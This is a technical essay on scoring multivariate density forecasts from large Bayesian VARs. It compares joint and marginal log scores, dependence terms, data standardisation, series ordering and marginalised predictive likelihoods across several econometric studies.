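According to the paper's text, adding common volatility to the tensor VAR raises the one-quarter-ahead score "from -8 to about -3", but the table shows a rise from −3.30 to −1.31. The text's figures match the gain from replacing the Minnesota VAR with the tensor VAR, with constant variances in both, which raises the score from −8.01 to −3.30. The table is the better guide, since the paper repeats −3.30 and −1.31 when it compares ranks. In 2025 Chan and Qi published the work as a chapter in *Recent Developments in Bayesian Econometrics and Their Applications*, with an abstract that draws the same conclusions.

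Common volatility raises the tensor VAR's average score by 1.99 one quarter ahead and by 1.09 four quarters ahead. One would expect a smaller gain at the longer horizon, because current economic turbulence predicts turbulence next quarter better than turbulence a year from now.

Common volatility scores higher than Cholesky volatility, which Chan and Qi take as a sign that the volatilities of macroeconomic series move together strongly. They may be right, but the evaluation window includes the pandemic, when many series became volatile at once, and Cholesky volatility scored higher in an earlier window.

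The table has no Minnesota VAR with stochastic volatility, so it cannot separate the part of the benchmark's deficit due to its 6,400 coefficients from the part due to its particular prior or its constant variances in this window. Luo and Griffin's results suggest that the coefficients account for the smaller part. They gave every model Cholesky volatility and scored forecasts from 1985 to 2019. One quarter ahead, their two tensor VARs beat a VAR with a more flexible Minnesota prior by 2.1 and 2.8 points, with total scores around −25. Four quarters ahead, the Minnesota VAR beat them by 1.3 and 3.1 points.

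### What a gap of 1.99 means

Like a switch from fractions to percent, standardising the data moves every model's score by the same amount. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation by which the economist divides series $i$, then the log density of the standardised data $z$ is

$$\log p(z) = \log p(y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log s_i$$

The last term does not depend on the model, so it cancels in the differences between models' average scores. This holds when the economist rescales finished forecasts. Rescaling the data before estimation can also change the forecasts themselves if the prior does not adjust to the new units.

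Exponentiating a difference in log scores gives a ratio of densities. If the scores are totals for all forty series, the gap of 1.99 means that the tensor VAR with common volatility placed $e^{1.99} \approx 7.3$ times as much density on the outcome as the one with constant variances. This ratio is a geometric mean over quarters and may not describe any single quarter. A lead of about 38 points in three quarters and none in the other 54 would give the same average.

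Some authors divide the joint score by the number of series to make panels of different sizes easier to compare. If Chan and Qi did so, 7.3 is the density ratio per series. The gap for the whole panel is then $40 \times 1.99 = 79.6$ points a quarter, and the density ratio for the panel is nearly $4 \times 10^{34}$. The next table shows both interpretations of the one-quarter-ahead gaps.

| Comparison | Printed gap | Density ratio per quarter, if scores are totals | Joint gap per quarter, if scores are per series |
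|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor VAR over Minnesota VAR, constant variances | 4.71 | 111 | 188.4 |
| Common volatility over constant variances | 1.99 | 7.3 | 79.6 |
| Common over Cholesky volatility | 1.01 | 2.7 | 40.4 |

The ranking is the same in both cases, but they differ in how strongly the data favour one model over another and in how extreme the worst quarters must have been.

### Totals or averages?

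For comparison, suppose a forecaster treats the forty standardised series as independent and predicts a standard normal distribution for each, every quarter. If the series have mean zero and variance one over the quarters scored, her expected score is −1.42 per series, or −56.8 in total. The per-series score is the same as the correct forecaster's in the GDP example.

If Chan and Qi's scores are totals, all four models beat her, and even the Minnesota VAR, at −8.01, is 49 points ahead. If the scores are averages per series, the tensor VAR with common volatility leads her by 0.11, and the other three models do worse than her. The Minnesota VAR would trail her by 6.59 per series, or about 15,000 points across the forty series and 57 quarters. Ordinary forecast errors cannot produce a deficit that large, but a few pandemic quarters could if the model's variances are constant.

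These figures alone do not rule out either interpretation. A high total is possible because the forty series overlap a great deal. Chan and Qi's panel includes eight interest rates and bond yields, and two measures of consumer prices. For two standardised series with correlation $\rho$, a forecaster who knows the correlation gains $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$ over one who ignores it, which is 1.16 points at a correlation of 0.95 and 1.96 at 0.99. But correlation alone would have to be implausibly strong to explain the whole level. If it were the same for every pair of series, it would have to be about 0.95 to raise the total from −56.8 to −1.31, and exchange rates and factory hours, for example, are not that closely correlated. Accurate forecasts and a calmer period than the full sample would also raise the total.

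Luo and Griffin's study is a better comparison because it gives the formula for its scores, which averages over quarters but does not divide by the number of series (its joint measure of point-forecast error does). More than thirty of its forty series are also in Chan and Qi's panel, and both studies standardise the data. Luo and Griffin's one-quarter-ahead total scores range from −23.8 to −28.5, or about −0.6 to −0.7 per series.

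They also scored a subset of twenty series. Their best tensor model scored −16.2 on the subset and −23.8 on all forty. The other twenty series lowered the total by less than 8 points because several are interest rates and stock market measures that closely track others in the panel. Twenty unpredictable, unrelated series would have lowered it by 28 points.

If Chan and Qi's numbers are totals, their tensor VAR beat Luo and Griffin's best model by about 20 points a quarter, even with constant variance and a window that includes the pandemic. Scaling could explain part of this gap, because extreme quarters in 2020 increase the standard deviations used to standardise the data, which raises every model's score. But to explain all 20 points, the typical standard deviation would have to be about 1.7 times as large as in Luo and Griffin's sample, which is hard to believe for bond yields or exchange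 rates. The numbers therefore seem more likely to be averages per series. This inference is indirect because the paper doesn't give a formula that would settle the question.

### Similar point forecasts, different scores

Chan and Qi also report root mean squared errors for six series, relative to the Minnesota VAR. A value below one means that the tensor VAR's point forecasts were more accurate.

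| Series | Constant, 1 quarter | Constant, 4 quarters | Common, 1 quarter | Common, 4 quarters | Cholesky, 1 quarter | Cholesky, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real personal income | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Real GDP | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Unemployment | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Consumer prices | 1.03 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
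| Federal funds rate | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 0.65 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The versions with constant variances and common volatility have almost identical errors. So, at least for these six series, the gain of 1.99 must come mostly from the width and shape of the density rather than its centre. A changing variance affects the point forecast only indirectly, by giving turbulent quarters less weight in estimating the coefficients, and this has little effect in a model with so few coefficients.

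The Cholesky version's one-quarter-ahead error for the federal funds rate is 46% larger than the Minnesota VAR's and 76% larger than that of the other two tensor VARs. Yet its joint score is 0.98 higher than that of the tensor VAR with constant variances. The joint score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to make a point forecast of next quarter's federal funds rate.

Higher ranks give the tensor VAR more indices, and Chan and Qi tried ranks up to ten. The table shows the one-quarter-ahead scores, with parameter counts for four lags.

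| Rank | Tensor parameters | Constant variances | Common volatility | Cholesky volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | −3.30 | −1.31 | −2.32 |
| 3 | 252 | −3.27 | −1.39 | −2.36 |
| 5 | 420 | −3.40 | −1.26 | −2.48 |
| 10 | 840 | −3.53 | −1.29 | −2.53 |

The three volatility specifications keep the same order at every rank, which is the most reassuring result in the paper. Chan and Qi conclude that the rank matters little, which is correct relative to the gaps between volatility specifications. But if the scores are per series, the difference of 0.05 between ranks one and five under common volatility is 2 points a quarter for the whole panel, or 114 over the window. The difference could also be simulation error, since the paper does not report how much the scores change when the calculation is repeated.

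Forecast accuracy for individual series can change substantially even when the joint score is stable. Going from rank one to rank five under common volatility barely changes the joint score, but it increases the error for the federal funds rate by 21% and reduces the error for consumer prices by 5%.

### Standardising with data from the future

Chan and Qi's description implies that they standardised each series with its mean and variance over the whole sample, which runs to 2024. A forecaster at the end of 2009 could not have known these values, because about a quarter of the observations used to calculate them (57 of 221) come from the evaluation window.

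The formula for rescaling shows that this would be harmless if it affected only the units, but it can also affect estimation. A tensor VAR with small coefficients and no intercept forecasts values close to zero, and zero is now an average that includes future data. Suppose a series' mean after 2009 is 0.3 standard deviations lower than before. A forecaster who uses the earlier mean is off by 0.3, while one who uses the whole-sample mean is off by 0.22. With a forecast variance of one, using the whole-sample mean raises the score by 0.02 points a quarter for one series and by 0.8 for forty uncorrelated series. The advantage shrinks at later forecast origins, as the average of past data moves towards the new mean.

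The variances can leak information through the prior. Chan and Qi place normal priors on the elements of the tensor, and how strongly a normal prior shrinks a coefficient depends on the scale of the data. If a few extreme quarters after 2009 double the standard deviation of a series, its earlier observations enter every estimation at half the size they otherwise would, and the same prior shrinks the coefficients by a different amount.

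All four models use the same standardised data, so much of the benefit probably cancels in the differences between their scores. It may not cancel completely, because models that shrink hard towards zero depend more on where zero is than models that estimate their own intercepts freely. The leak also helps the standard normal forecast, which takes its mean and variance from the full sample, so scoring below it is weaker evidence against a model than it first appears.

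The economist can easily fix this by standardising at each forecast origin with data up to that quarter, estimating the models, and then subtracting the sum of the $\log s_i$ from the log densities to convert them to fixed units. Luo and Griffin describe the same standardisation as Chan and Qi, so the problem is not limited to one paper.

### The order of the series

Under Cholesky volatility the score also depends on the order in which the economist lists the series. Chan, Koop and Yu (2021), in *Large Order-Invariant Bayesian VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, show why this gets worse in large panels. The triangular matrix $B$ builds each surprise from a shock of its own and the surprises of all the series listed before it:

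$$u_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad u_2 = \varepsilon_2 - b_{21}u_1, \qquad u_3 = \varepsilon_3 - b_{31}u_1 - b_{32}u_2$$

Suppose every shock has variance one, and every $b$ has an independent prior with mean zero and variance one. Before the model is fitted to any data, the first surprise has variance $1$, the second $1+1=2$, the third $1+1+2=4$, and the $i$-th $2^{i-1}$. The fortieth surprise has a standard deviation about 740,000 times that of the first, although the economist made the same assumptions about both series.

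A tighter prior on the $b$'s reduces the problem. If the prior variance is $v$, the variance of the $i$-th surprise is $(1+v)^{i-1}$. At $v = 0.1$ the fortieth series has 41 times the variance of the first, and at $v = 0.01$ it has about 1.5 times. The data correct the prior to some extent, but later equations have more $b$'s to estimate, up to 39 in the last.

Economists sometimes have a reason to choose a particular order. Luo and Griffin put series that respond to the federal funds rate with a delay first, then the rate itself, then series that respond immediately. This doesn't determine the order within each group, and forty series have about $8 \times 10^{47}$ possible orders. Chan and colleagues propose letting $B$ be any invertible matrix instead of a triangular one, which makes the results independent of the order. In their forecasting exercise with twenty series, this model forecast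 best, and the conventional triangular model forecast poorly under some orders.

Luo and Griffin repeated their own comparison with the unrestricted matrix. The table shows their one-quarter-ahead totals. The normal-gamma and horseshoe priors, which are alternatives to the Minnesota prior, shrink most coefficients close to zero and leave a few large.

| Model | 20 series, triangular | 20 series, unrestricted | 40 series, triangular | 40 series, unrestricted |
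|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor VAR | −16.4 | −16.3 | −24.5 | −29.6 |
| Tensor VAR with own lags | −16.2 | −15.8 | −23.8 | −27.9 |
| VAR, Minnesota prior | −15.9 | −17.9 | −26.6 | −39.4 |
| VAR, normal-gamma prior | −16.5 | −18.5 | −28.5 | −71.2 |
| VAR, horseshoe prior | −17.3 | −18.4 | −27.9 | −74.7 |

With forty series, every model scores worse without the triangular restriction, and two of them much worse. These scores don't show that the order of the series is harmless, because Luo and Griffin changed the prior at the same time. The prior on the triangular matrix shrinks its elements strongly, while each of the 1,600 elements of the unrestricted matrix has a standard normal prior. They also found that some of their Markov chains explored the posterior poorly in the unrestricted version. With twenty series the differences are small, but the best model still changes with the treatment of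 $B$, from the Minnesota VAR with the triangular matrix to the tensor VAR with own lags without it.

The score for Cholesky volatility depends on the order of the series, and Chan and Qi report only one value, −2.32. The score for common volatility is the same for any order. Scoring the Cholesky model under twenty or thirty random orders would show whether −1.31 lies outside its range of scores.

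## When joint and separate scores disagree

In Chan and Qi's comparison, the tensor VAR with Cholesky volatility made the worst one-quarter-ahead point forecasts of the federal funds rate, but it had a higher joint score than the version with constant variances. Joint scores often disagree with the scores of individual series, for two main reasons. A joint score adds up gains and losses across series, so a large loss on one can cancel gains on several others. It also depends on how well the model forecast the series' movements together, which separate scores do not measure.

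### The dependence term

For two series, the joint density is the density of the first outcome times the density of the second given the first. Multiplying and dividing by the marginal density of the second outcome, then taking logarithms, gives

$$\log p(y_1,y_2)=\log p_1(y_1)+\log p_2(y_2)+\log\frac{p(y_2\mid y_1)}{p_2(y_2)}$$

The first two terms are the marginal log scores. The third is the change in the log density of the second outcome once the forecaster knows the first, and it is zero if the model treats the series as independent. With $n$ series the identity becomes

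$$\log p(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(y_i)+\log c\big(F_1(y_1),\dots,F_n(y_n)\big)$$

where $F_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to values of series $i$ up to the outcome, and $c$ is the copula density, which describes the dependence between series separately from their marginal distributions. *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* (2024) uses this identity to split the log score into a marginal score and a copula score, here called the dependence term.

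Suppose two series each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. Three forecasters all get the marginal distributions right but claim different correlations. For a normal forecast with correlation $r$, the dependence term is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\log(1-r^2)-\frac{r^2(y_1^2+y_2^2)-2r\,y_1y_2}{2(1-r^2)}$$

| Forecast correlation | Outcomes +1 and +1 | Outcomes +1 and −1 | Long-run average |
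|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.96 | −3.49 | 0.51 |
| 0 (independence) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 (wrong sign) | −3.49 | 0.96 | −3.04 |

The two marginal scores add up to −2.84 for all three forecasters and either pair of outcomes, but the best and worst forecasters' joint scores differ by 3.56 points a quarter on average. Two models with identical marginal forecasts can therefore have very different joint scores. The correct forecast scores below the independent one in about 17% of quarters, when the series move apart.

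For $n$ jointly normal series, the average dependence term of a correct forecast is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det R$, where $R$ is the correlation matrix. Averaging over posterior draws with different volatilities also creates dependence, even without correlation. If half the draws give both series a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half give both 1.5, the dependence term is 0.69 when both outcomes are 3, and −0.69 when one is 3 and the other is 0. A model with common stochastic volatility can therefore gain from the dependence term when many series become volatile at once.

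The economist can compute the marginal scores from the same draws as the joint score. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak show that one quarter ahead, the marginal density of a group of series can be computed from just the matching block of the forecast mean and covariance matrix. At longer horizons, the economist also has to average over the simulated paths of the other series. Subtracting the marginal scores from the joint score gives the dependence term.

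### Eleven series and their common shocks

Kastner and Huber (2018), in *Sparse Bayesian Vector Autoregressions in Huge Dimensions*, estimated a VAR with 215 quarterly US series and one lag. It has 46,440 coefficients, including the intercepts, and their preferred prior, the Dirichlet-Laplace, shrinks most of these almost to zero while leaving a few large. The covariance matrix of the surprises has a factor structure:

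$$\Sigma_t=\Lambda V_t\Lambda'+D_t$$

The diagonal matrix $V_t$ contains the changing variances of a few common shocks, or factors, and $\Lambda$ contains each factor's effect on each series. The diagonal matrix $D_t$ contains the variances specific to each series. With no factors, $\Sigma_t$ is diagonal, so the model treats the surprises in different series as uncorrelated.

They scored one-quarter-ahead forecasts of eleven series over 100 quarters, starting with the third quarter of 1990. The eleven are GDP, industrial production, payroll employment, unemployment, housing starts, consumer prices, producer prices, the federal funds rate, the ten-year Treasury yield, the dollar-sterling exchange rate and the S&P 500. The table gives total joint scores for four of their nine models. Dividing each total by 100 gives the average per quarter.

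| Model | No factors | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, Dirichlet-Laplace prior (strong shrinkage) | −1,049 | −992 | −912 | −926 | −935 |
| VAR, normal-gamma prior (Bayesian Lasso) | −1,068 | −1,034 | −976 | −977 | −978 |
| VAR, Minnesota prior (looser version) | −1,101 | −1,039 | −984 | −1,007 | −1,018 |
| No VAR, forecast mean of zero | −1,208 | −1,108 | −1,102 | −1,066 | −1,061 |

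In the best model, the first factor adds 57 points and the second adds 80, while a third lowers the score. The three best models all score highest with two factors, but five of the nine score highest with three or four. Kastner and Huber nonetheless call two factors a reasonable choice for most models, though they stress that the choice depends on how many series the economist scores.

The separate scores would have led to a different choice. Kastner and Huber report them for three series, and the next table shows how they change when the number of factors goes from zero to two.

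| Prior | Output | Inflation | Federal funds rate | Joint, 11 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet-Laplace | −6 | −7 | +6 | +137 |
| Normal-gamma | −5 | −12 | +3 | +92 |
| Minnesota | −14 | −17 | 0 | +117 |

An economist who looked only at output and inflation would leave the factors out. Kastner and Huber's explanation is that the factors add parameters to estimate, but a marginal score ignores the relations between series, so getting those relations right does not improve it.

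The joint gain of 137 points, or 1.37 a quarter, must come largely from the dependence term unless the eight unreported series behaved very differently from these three. The dependence term would average about 1.37 a quarter if the surprises in GDP, industrial production, payrolls and unemployment (with its sign reversed) had a correlation of about 0.73 in every pair, which is not extreme. The factors helped most during the 2008 financial crisis, when most measures of real activity fell together. In the two-series example, the correct joint forecast scores 4.5 points more than the independent one when both series fall by three standard deviations.

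(The levels of the output scores look odd. The best model's total is −3, or −0.03 a quarter, for a series standardised over the full sample. A normal forecast would need errors only about a quarter as large as the series' standard deviation to score that well, which is far better than forecasters usually manage for GDP growth. The comparison between numbers of factors uses only differences, so a constant error in the units would not affect it.)

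### Strong on interest rates, weak on inflation

Dependence matters much less in *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (Hauzenberger, Huber and Onorante, 2020). The paper compares VARs with 3, 21 and 165 US series, all with five lags and constant error variances, and scores every model on the same three series: output, consumer price inflation and the federal funds rate. The forecasts run from 1990 to 2018.

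In the largest VAR, each equation has 826 coefficients. A Minnesota prior shrinks most of them close to zero but never exactly to zero, and the remaining uncertainty about hundreds of small coefficients can add up and make the forecasts too wide. Hauzenberger and colleagues therefore add a step that sets small coefficients and small elements of the inverse covariance matrix to zero in each posterior draw. A penalty, $\lambda$, controls how many zeros the step creates.

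The table shows one-quarter-ahead scores relative to a three-series VAR without this step. The size of the gaps suggests they are totals over the roughly 116 quarters, not averages. The last column is the joint score minus the three marginal scores, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Output | Inflation | Interest rate | Joint | Dependence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 series, λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
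| 21 series, no zeros | 17.4 | −2.3 | 6.8 | 20.0 | −1.8 |
| 21 series, λ = 0.1 | 19.2 | −6.6 | 18.9 | 30.0 | −1.4 |
| 165 series, medium prior, λ = 0.01 | 13.9 | −19.8 | 19.8 | 8.6 | −5.3 |
| 165 series, loose prior, λ = 0.01 | 17.1 | −28.7 | 24.4 | −1.5 | −14.4 |
| 165 series, loose prior, λ = 1 | −2.7 | −71.8 | 32.7 | −46.1 | −4.3 |

The medium-sized VAR with λ = 0.1 has the highest joint score, and the best small VAR beats thirteen of the fifteen large ones. But the large VARs have the three best interest-rate scores, and with a small penalty they come close to the best output score. Their joint scores are low because they all score worse than the benchmark on inflation.

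Hauzenberger and colleagues note that the large VARs are competitive for readers who put little weight on inflation. The output and interest-rate scores sum to 41.5 for the large VAR with a loose prior and λ = 0.01, and to 38.1 for the medium-sized VAR with λ = 0.1. The medium-sized VAR scores higher than this large VAR when inflation is included.

The inflation losses come mainly from the width of the forecasts. With a loose prior, the large VAR's root mean squared error for inflation is 10% above the benchmark's when λ is 0.01 and 9% above it when λ is 1. The point forecasts are therefore about equally accurate, but the inflation scores differ by 43 points. In their one-year-ahead calibration tests, Hauzenberger and colleagues find that the inflation forecasts were already too narrow, that setting coefficients to zero narrowed them further, and that this did the most harm around the sharp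 fall in inflation at the end of 2008. A single quarter can greatly lower such a model's score. If two normal forecasts have the same mean but one is half as wide, an outcome six standard deviations from the mean of the wider forecast is twelve from the mean of the narrower one, which then scores 53 points lower.

Four quarters ahead the pattern is similar. The large VAR with a loose prior and λ = 1 beats the benchmark by 43.0 points on the interest rate but trails it by 77.5 on inflation, which leaves its joint score 30.9 points below the benchmark's. The best medium-sized VAR has a joint score 23.5 points above the benchmark's.

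Little of this comes from dependence, as the last column of the table shows. In 30 of the 32 comparisons with the benchmark, the joint score is within eight points of the sum of the marginal scores, or 0.07 a quarter. One exception is the large VAR with a dependence term of −14.4, but even there the model may not have forecast dependence poorly. The copula density uses the model's own marginal distributions, so errors in the marginals can affect it. Suppose a forecaster in the two-series example gets the correlation of 0.8 right but sets the mean of one series one standard deviation too high. Her average dependence term is −0.38, worse than if she had forecast independence. For this reason, *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* concludes that economists can compare dependence forecasts separately only when the marginals are given and fixed.

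Dependence also matters little in other comparisons on three series. *Bayesian Nonlinear Regression using Sums of Simple Functions* (Huber, 2023) compares two kinds of nonlinear VAR on unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate from 1990 to 2019. In all 21 versions, the difference in average joint scores is within 0.06 points of the sum of the three marginal differences. Kastner and Huber's result is probably so different partly because their comparison includes models that ignore correlation between surprises. They also scored eleven series rather than three, which raises the number of pairs from three to 55.

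### A policy rate near zero

The Federal Reserve held its policy rate near zero from December 2008 to December 2015, almost a quarter of the evaluation window in Hauzenberger and colleagues' study. They attribute the large VARs' interest-rate scores mainly to this period. A model that sets most coefficients in the interest-rate equation to zero produces a narrow forecast centred on zero, and the outcome stayed there throughout the period.

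A narrow forecast of a series that barely moves can greatly raise a model's log score. Suppose two models forecast no change in the interest rate, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and the other with 0.25. Each quarter that the rate does not change, the narrower forecast scores higher by log 2, or 0.69. Over 28 such quarters it gains 19.4 points, slightly more than the medium-sized VAR's total interest-rate gain in the table. Halving the standard deviation again would add another 19.4, and the gain has no upper limit as long as the rate does not move.

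Some of the gain is a real improvement, because the original forecasts were too wide. If a model is well calibrated, its forecast errors, scaled by the forecast's spread, have a variance of one. In the large VAR with a loose prior, this variance was 0.16 for the interest rate one year ahead, and setting coefficients to zero raised it to about 0.5. But, as in the GDP example, a few large surprises can outweigh the many small gains from a narrow forecast. If the rate rises by 1.4 percentage points in a quarter, the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.25 scores 11 points lower than the one with 0.5. Two such quarters would lower the narrower forecast's relative score by more than the 28 quiet quarters raised it, and the federal funds rate rose by about that much in both the third and fourth quarters of 2022.

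### The argument for scoring jointly

Policy questions are often about combinations of outcomes. In *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria*, Gerard and Nimark (2008) give the example of a central bank that wants to know the probability that inflation and GDP growth will both be below average four quarters from now. If each has an even chance of being below average and the two are independent, the probability is 25%. If they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, it is about 40%, and with a correlation of −0.8, about 10%. The marginal forecasts are the same in all three cases, so separate scores cannot show which probability is right.

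*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) points out that any scoring rule that evaluates each series separately cannot distinguish between forecasts with the same marginals. Weighting the series differently does not help. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) shows that a weighted sum of proper marginal scores can identify the correct marginal distributions but not the correlations, and proposes combining it with a separate score for the copula.

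Modelling dependence does not always improve forecasts of joint events. *Vine Copula VAR* (2026) forecasts the probability that US employment and industrial production will both fall. To isolate the effect of modelling dependence, it includes a version with the same marginal forecasts but no dependence between surprises. It measures accuracy by the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is one if both fell and zero otherwise. Neither modelling the dependence nor adding more series lowered the loss in every comparison. Before 2020, going from three series to fourteen reduced it from 0.0495 to 0.0446 (p = 0.052).

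Gerard and Nimark's own results show that a joint score can appear to reward good forecasts of dependence between series when it does not. They used predictive likelihoods to weight thirteen models of Australian GDP growth, inflation and the cash rate, the central bank's policy rate. When they scored the three series jointly eight quarters ahead, 84% of the weight went to one factor-augmented VAR, which adds a common factor from a large dataset to the three series. When they scored GDP growth alone, no model received more than 20%.

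Setting the correlations between forecast errors to zero and recalculating the joint scores barely changed the weights. The correlations were small, and the same models tended to forecast all three series well. Small leads in log score on several series can add up to a large difference in weight. A model that is one point ahead on a single series gets 2.7 times its rival's weight, while a model that is one point ahead on each of three unrelated series gets 20 times.

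### Objections, and reporting both scores

One badly forecast series can dominate the joint score, as inflation did for the large VARs. *MVG-CRPS* (2024) notes that the log score is still sensitive to outliers when it covers several series jointly. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several series, is an alternative, but it can change little when a forecast gets the dependence between series wrong.

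Two nearly identical series can also dominate the joint score. Suppose two standardised series have a true correlation of 0.95, and a forecaster gets both marginal distributions exactly right. Using the correct correlation would raise her joint score by 1.16 points a quarter over assuming independence, as calculated earlier. If she uses 0.99 instead, this gain disappears, and if she uses 0.999, she scores 21.4 points a quarter worse than under independence.

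This happens because the quadratic term measures the gap between the two outcomes against a very small forecast variance. With a forecast correlation of 0.99, the forecast standard deviation of the gap is only 0.14. If one series is 0.25 and the other is −0.25, neither outcome is unusual, but their gap of 0.5 is 3.5 standard deviations. The joint score is then 4.2 points lower than under independence. Large panels contain many pairs that could cause this problem, such as total and private payroll employment, which are both in Hauzenberger and colleagues' largest dataset.

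The extreme case is an exact identity among the series. If a panel contains the changes in two interest rates and the level of the spread between them, last quarter's spread and the two changes determine this quarter's spread exactly. The correct forecast covariance matrix then has a determinant of zero, so the correct joint forecast has no density. In an estimated model, the spread may differ slightly from the value the identity implies. The model can raise its score without limit by shrinking the forecast variance of that difference toward zero, even though this does not improve its forecasts of the economy. Leaving one of the three series out of the score removes the problem.

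Critics can also object that a joint score doesn't show which series a model forecasts poorly. The large VAR with a joint score of −1.5 looks almost the same as the benchmark, but it is 24.4 points better on the interest rate and 28.7 points worse on inflation. A central bank would want to know this before using the model to forecast inflation.

Researchers usually answer these objections by reporting both joint and marginal scores. *Minnesota BART* (2025), which studies a nonlinear VAR built from regression trees, reports both for three series. It also plots cumulative marginal scores for GDP and the federal funds rate, so readers can see when each model gained or lost. The marginal scores show which series a model forecast badly, and the gap between their sum and the joint score is a first indication of whether dependence between the series mattered.

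Economists who want to know why two joint scores differ can use a formal test. *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* proposes a two-step test that gives priority to the marginals and then compares the copulas. In one of its applications, an ordinary test on the total log score rejects equal accuracy but does not identify the source of the difference, which the two-step test attributes to the copula forecasts. *Out-of-sample comparison of copula specifications in multivariate density forecasts* offers a test that compares only the copulas. Applied to daily exchange-rate returns against the dollar, it favours a Student t copula over a normal one. The t copula gives more probability to extreme movements in several series at once, which a correlation matrix alone cannot describe.

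## Euro-area models, 1999 to 2011: scoring a chosen subset of series

Kastner and Huber estimated a VAR with 215 series but scored it on eleven. Economists comparing models of different sizes have to choose which series to score, because joint densities for different numbers of series are on different scales. Berg (2015), in *Multivariate Forecasting with BVARs and DSGE Models*, forecasts 15 euro-area series with a Bayesian VAR. One quarter ahead, the same forecasts have an average log score of −4.23 on three of the series, −9.88 on seven and −24.37 on all 15. If he had scored every model on everything it forecasts, a VAR with only three series would have appeared better by about 20 points a quarter.

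Ding and Karlsson (2012), in *Model averaging and variable selection in VAR models*, point out that likelihoods aren't comparable between models that contain different series. They build on Andersson and Karlsson's 2009 proposal to choose a few core series that every model includes and score each model on those alone.

### Removing the other series from the forecast

Let $a$ stand for the core series and $b$ for all the others in the model. The marginalised predictive likelihood is the joint density with $b$ integrated out, evaluated at the outcome for $a$:

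$$p(a_{t+h}\mid y_{1:t},M)=\int p(a_{t+h},b_{t+h}\mid y_{1:t},M)\;db_{t+h}$$

The score leaves out only the future values of the other series. Their past values stay in $y_{1:t}$, so a large model can still use them to forecast the core series. The score therefore measures whether the other series helped to forecast the core ones, not how well the model forecast the other series.

For a normal forecast, the integral takes no work. Suppose a model forecasts GDP growth, inflation and the change in the oil price with

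$$m=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.4\\1.0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.02&1.4\\0.02&0.09&1.8\\1.4&1.8&144\end{pmatrix}$$

To score GDP growth and inflation, the economist deletes the last entry of $m$ and the last row and column of $V$, and evaluates the two-variable normal density that remains. She does this for every posterior draw and averages the densities, as in the full joint score.

Marginalising averages over the possible oil prices instead of conditioning on the one that occurred. In this example, inflation and the oil price have a correlation of 0.5. If oil rises by 25% instead of the expected 1%, conditioning on the rise would raise the inflation forecast from 0.4 to 0.7 and reduce its standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.26. The larger model's forecast would then use information that nobody had at the forecast origin.

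Scores for a subset of series are still a fair way to compare forecasts, but differences between sums of one-quarter-ahead scores are no longer log Bayes factors. Each quarter's density depends on past values of series that the score leaves out, so the product of these densities is not the density of the core series' history. Ding and Karlsson accordingly note that model weights computed from marginalised predictive likelihoods are not, strictly speaking, posterior probabilities.

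### The Kalman filter with missing series

DSGE models, which take their equations from economic theory, contain variables such as productivity shocks that do not appear in any dataset. Economists therefore write the models in state-space form, with one equation for the model's variables $\xi_t$ and another for the data:

$$\xi_t=\Phi\,\xi_{t-1}+G\,\varepsilon_t,\qquad y_t=c+H\,\xi_t+\eta_t$$

The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ are independent with variance one, and the measurement errors $\eta_t$ have covariance matrix $R$. The Kalman filter goes through the sample quarter by quarter. It predicts $\xi_t$ from the estimate for the previous quarter, then corrects the prediction using the new data. If the estimate at the forecast origin has mean $\hat\xi$ and covariance matrix $P$, the forecast for the next quarter is normal with

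$$m=c+H\Phi\hat\xi,\qquad V=H(\Phi P\Phi'+GG')H'+R$$

Statisticians have long used a version of the filter that handles missing data. When a series is missing in some quarter, the filter leaves out that series' rows and makes the correction with the rest. Warne, Coenen and Christoffel (2013), in *Predictive likelihood comparisons with DSGE and DSGE-VAR models*, score a subset by treating the other series as missing. In a quarter with no data, the filter predicts without correcting, so an economist can forecast four quarters ahead by running it through three empty quarters. She then averages the likelihood over posterior draws of the parameters, without simulating the future series.

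### A Bayesian VAR that led until the recession

Warne, Coenen and Christoffel (2017), in *Marginalized Predictive Likelihood Comparisons of Linear Gaussian State-Space Models*, applied the method to the euro area, evaluating forecasts from the first quarter of 1999 to the last quarter of 2011. They compared a DSGE model, a Bayesian VAR, a DSGE-VAR and a multivariate random walk. A DSGE-VAR is a VAR whose prior pulls the coefficients towards the values a DSGE model implies. In the paper's 2013 version, the DSGE model was the New Area-Wide Model, which describes the euro area as a small open economy.

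The Bayesian VAR generally gave the best density forecasts. Its forecasts became substantially worse when the Great Recession of 2008 and 2009 began, most visibly for real GDP at longer horizons. The DSGE model and the DSGE-VAR did better on those longer-horizon GDP forecasts.

### The opposite ranking over the same years

Berg's evaluation also runs from the first quarter of 1999, when the euro was introduced, to the last quarter of 2011. He used 38 quarterly series starting in 1984, mostly from the September 2012 version of the European Central Bank's Area-wide Model database. The first forecast origin is the last quarter of 1998, which leaves 60 quarters for estimation. There are 49 forecasts at each horizon from one to four quarters.

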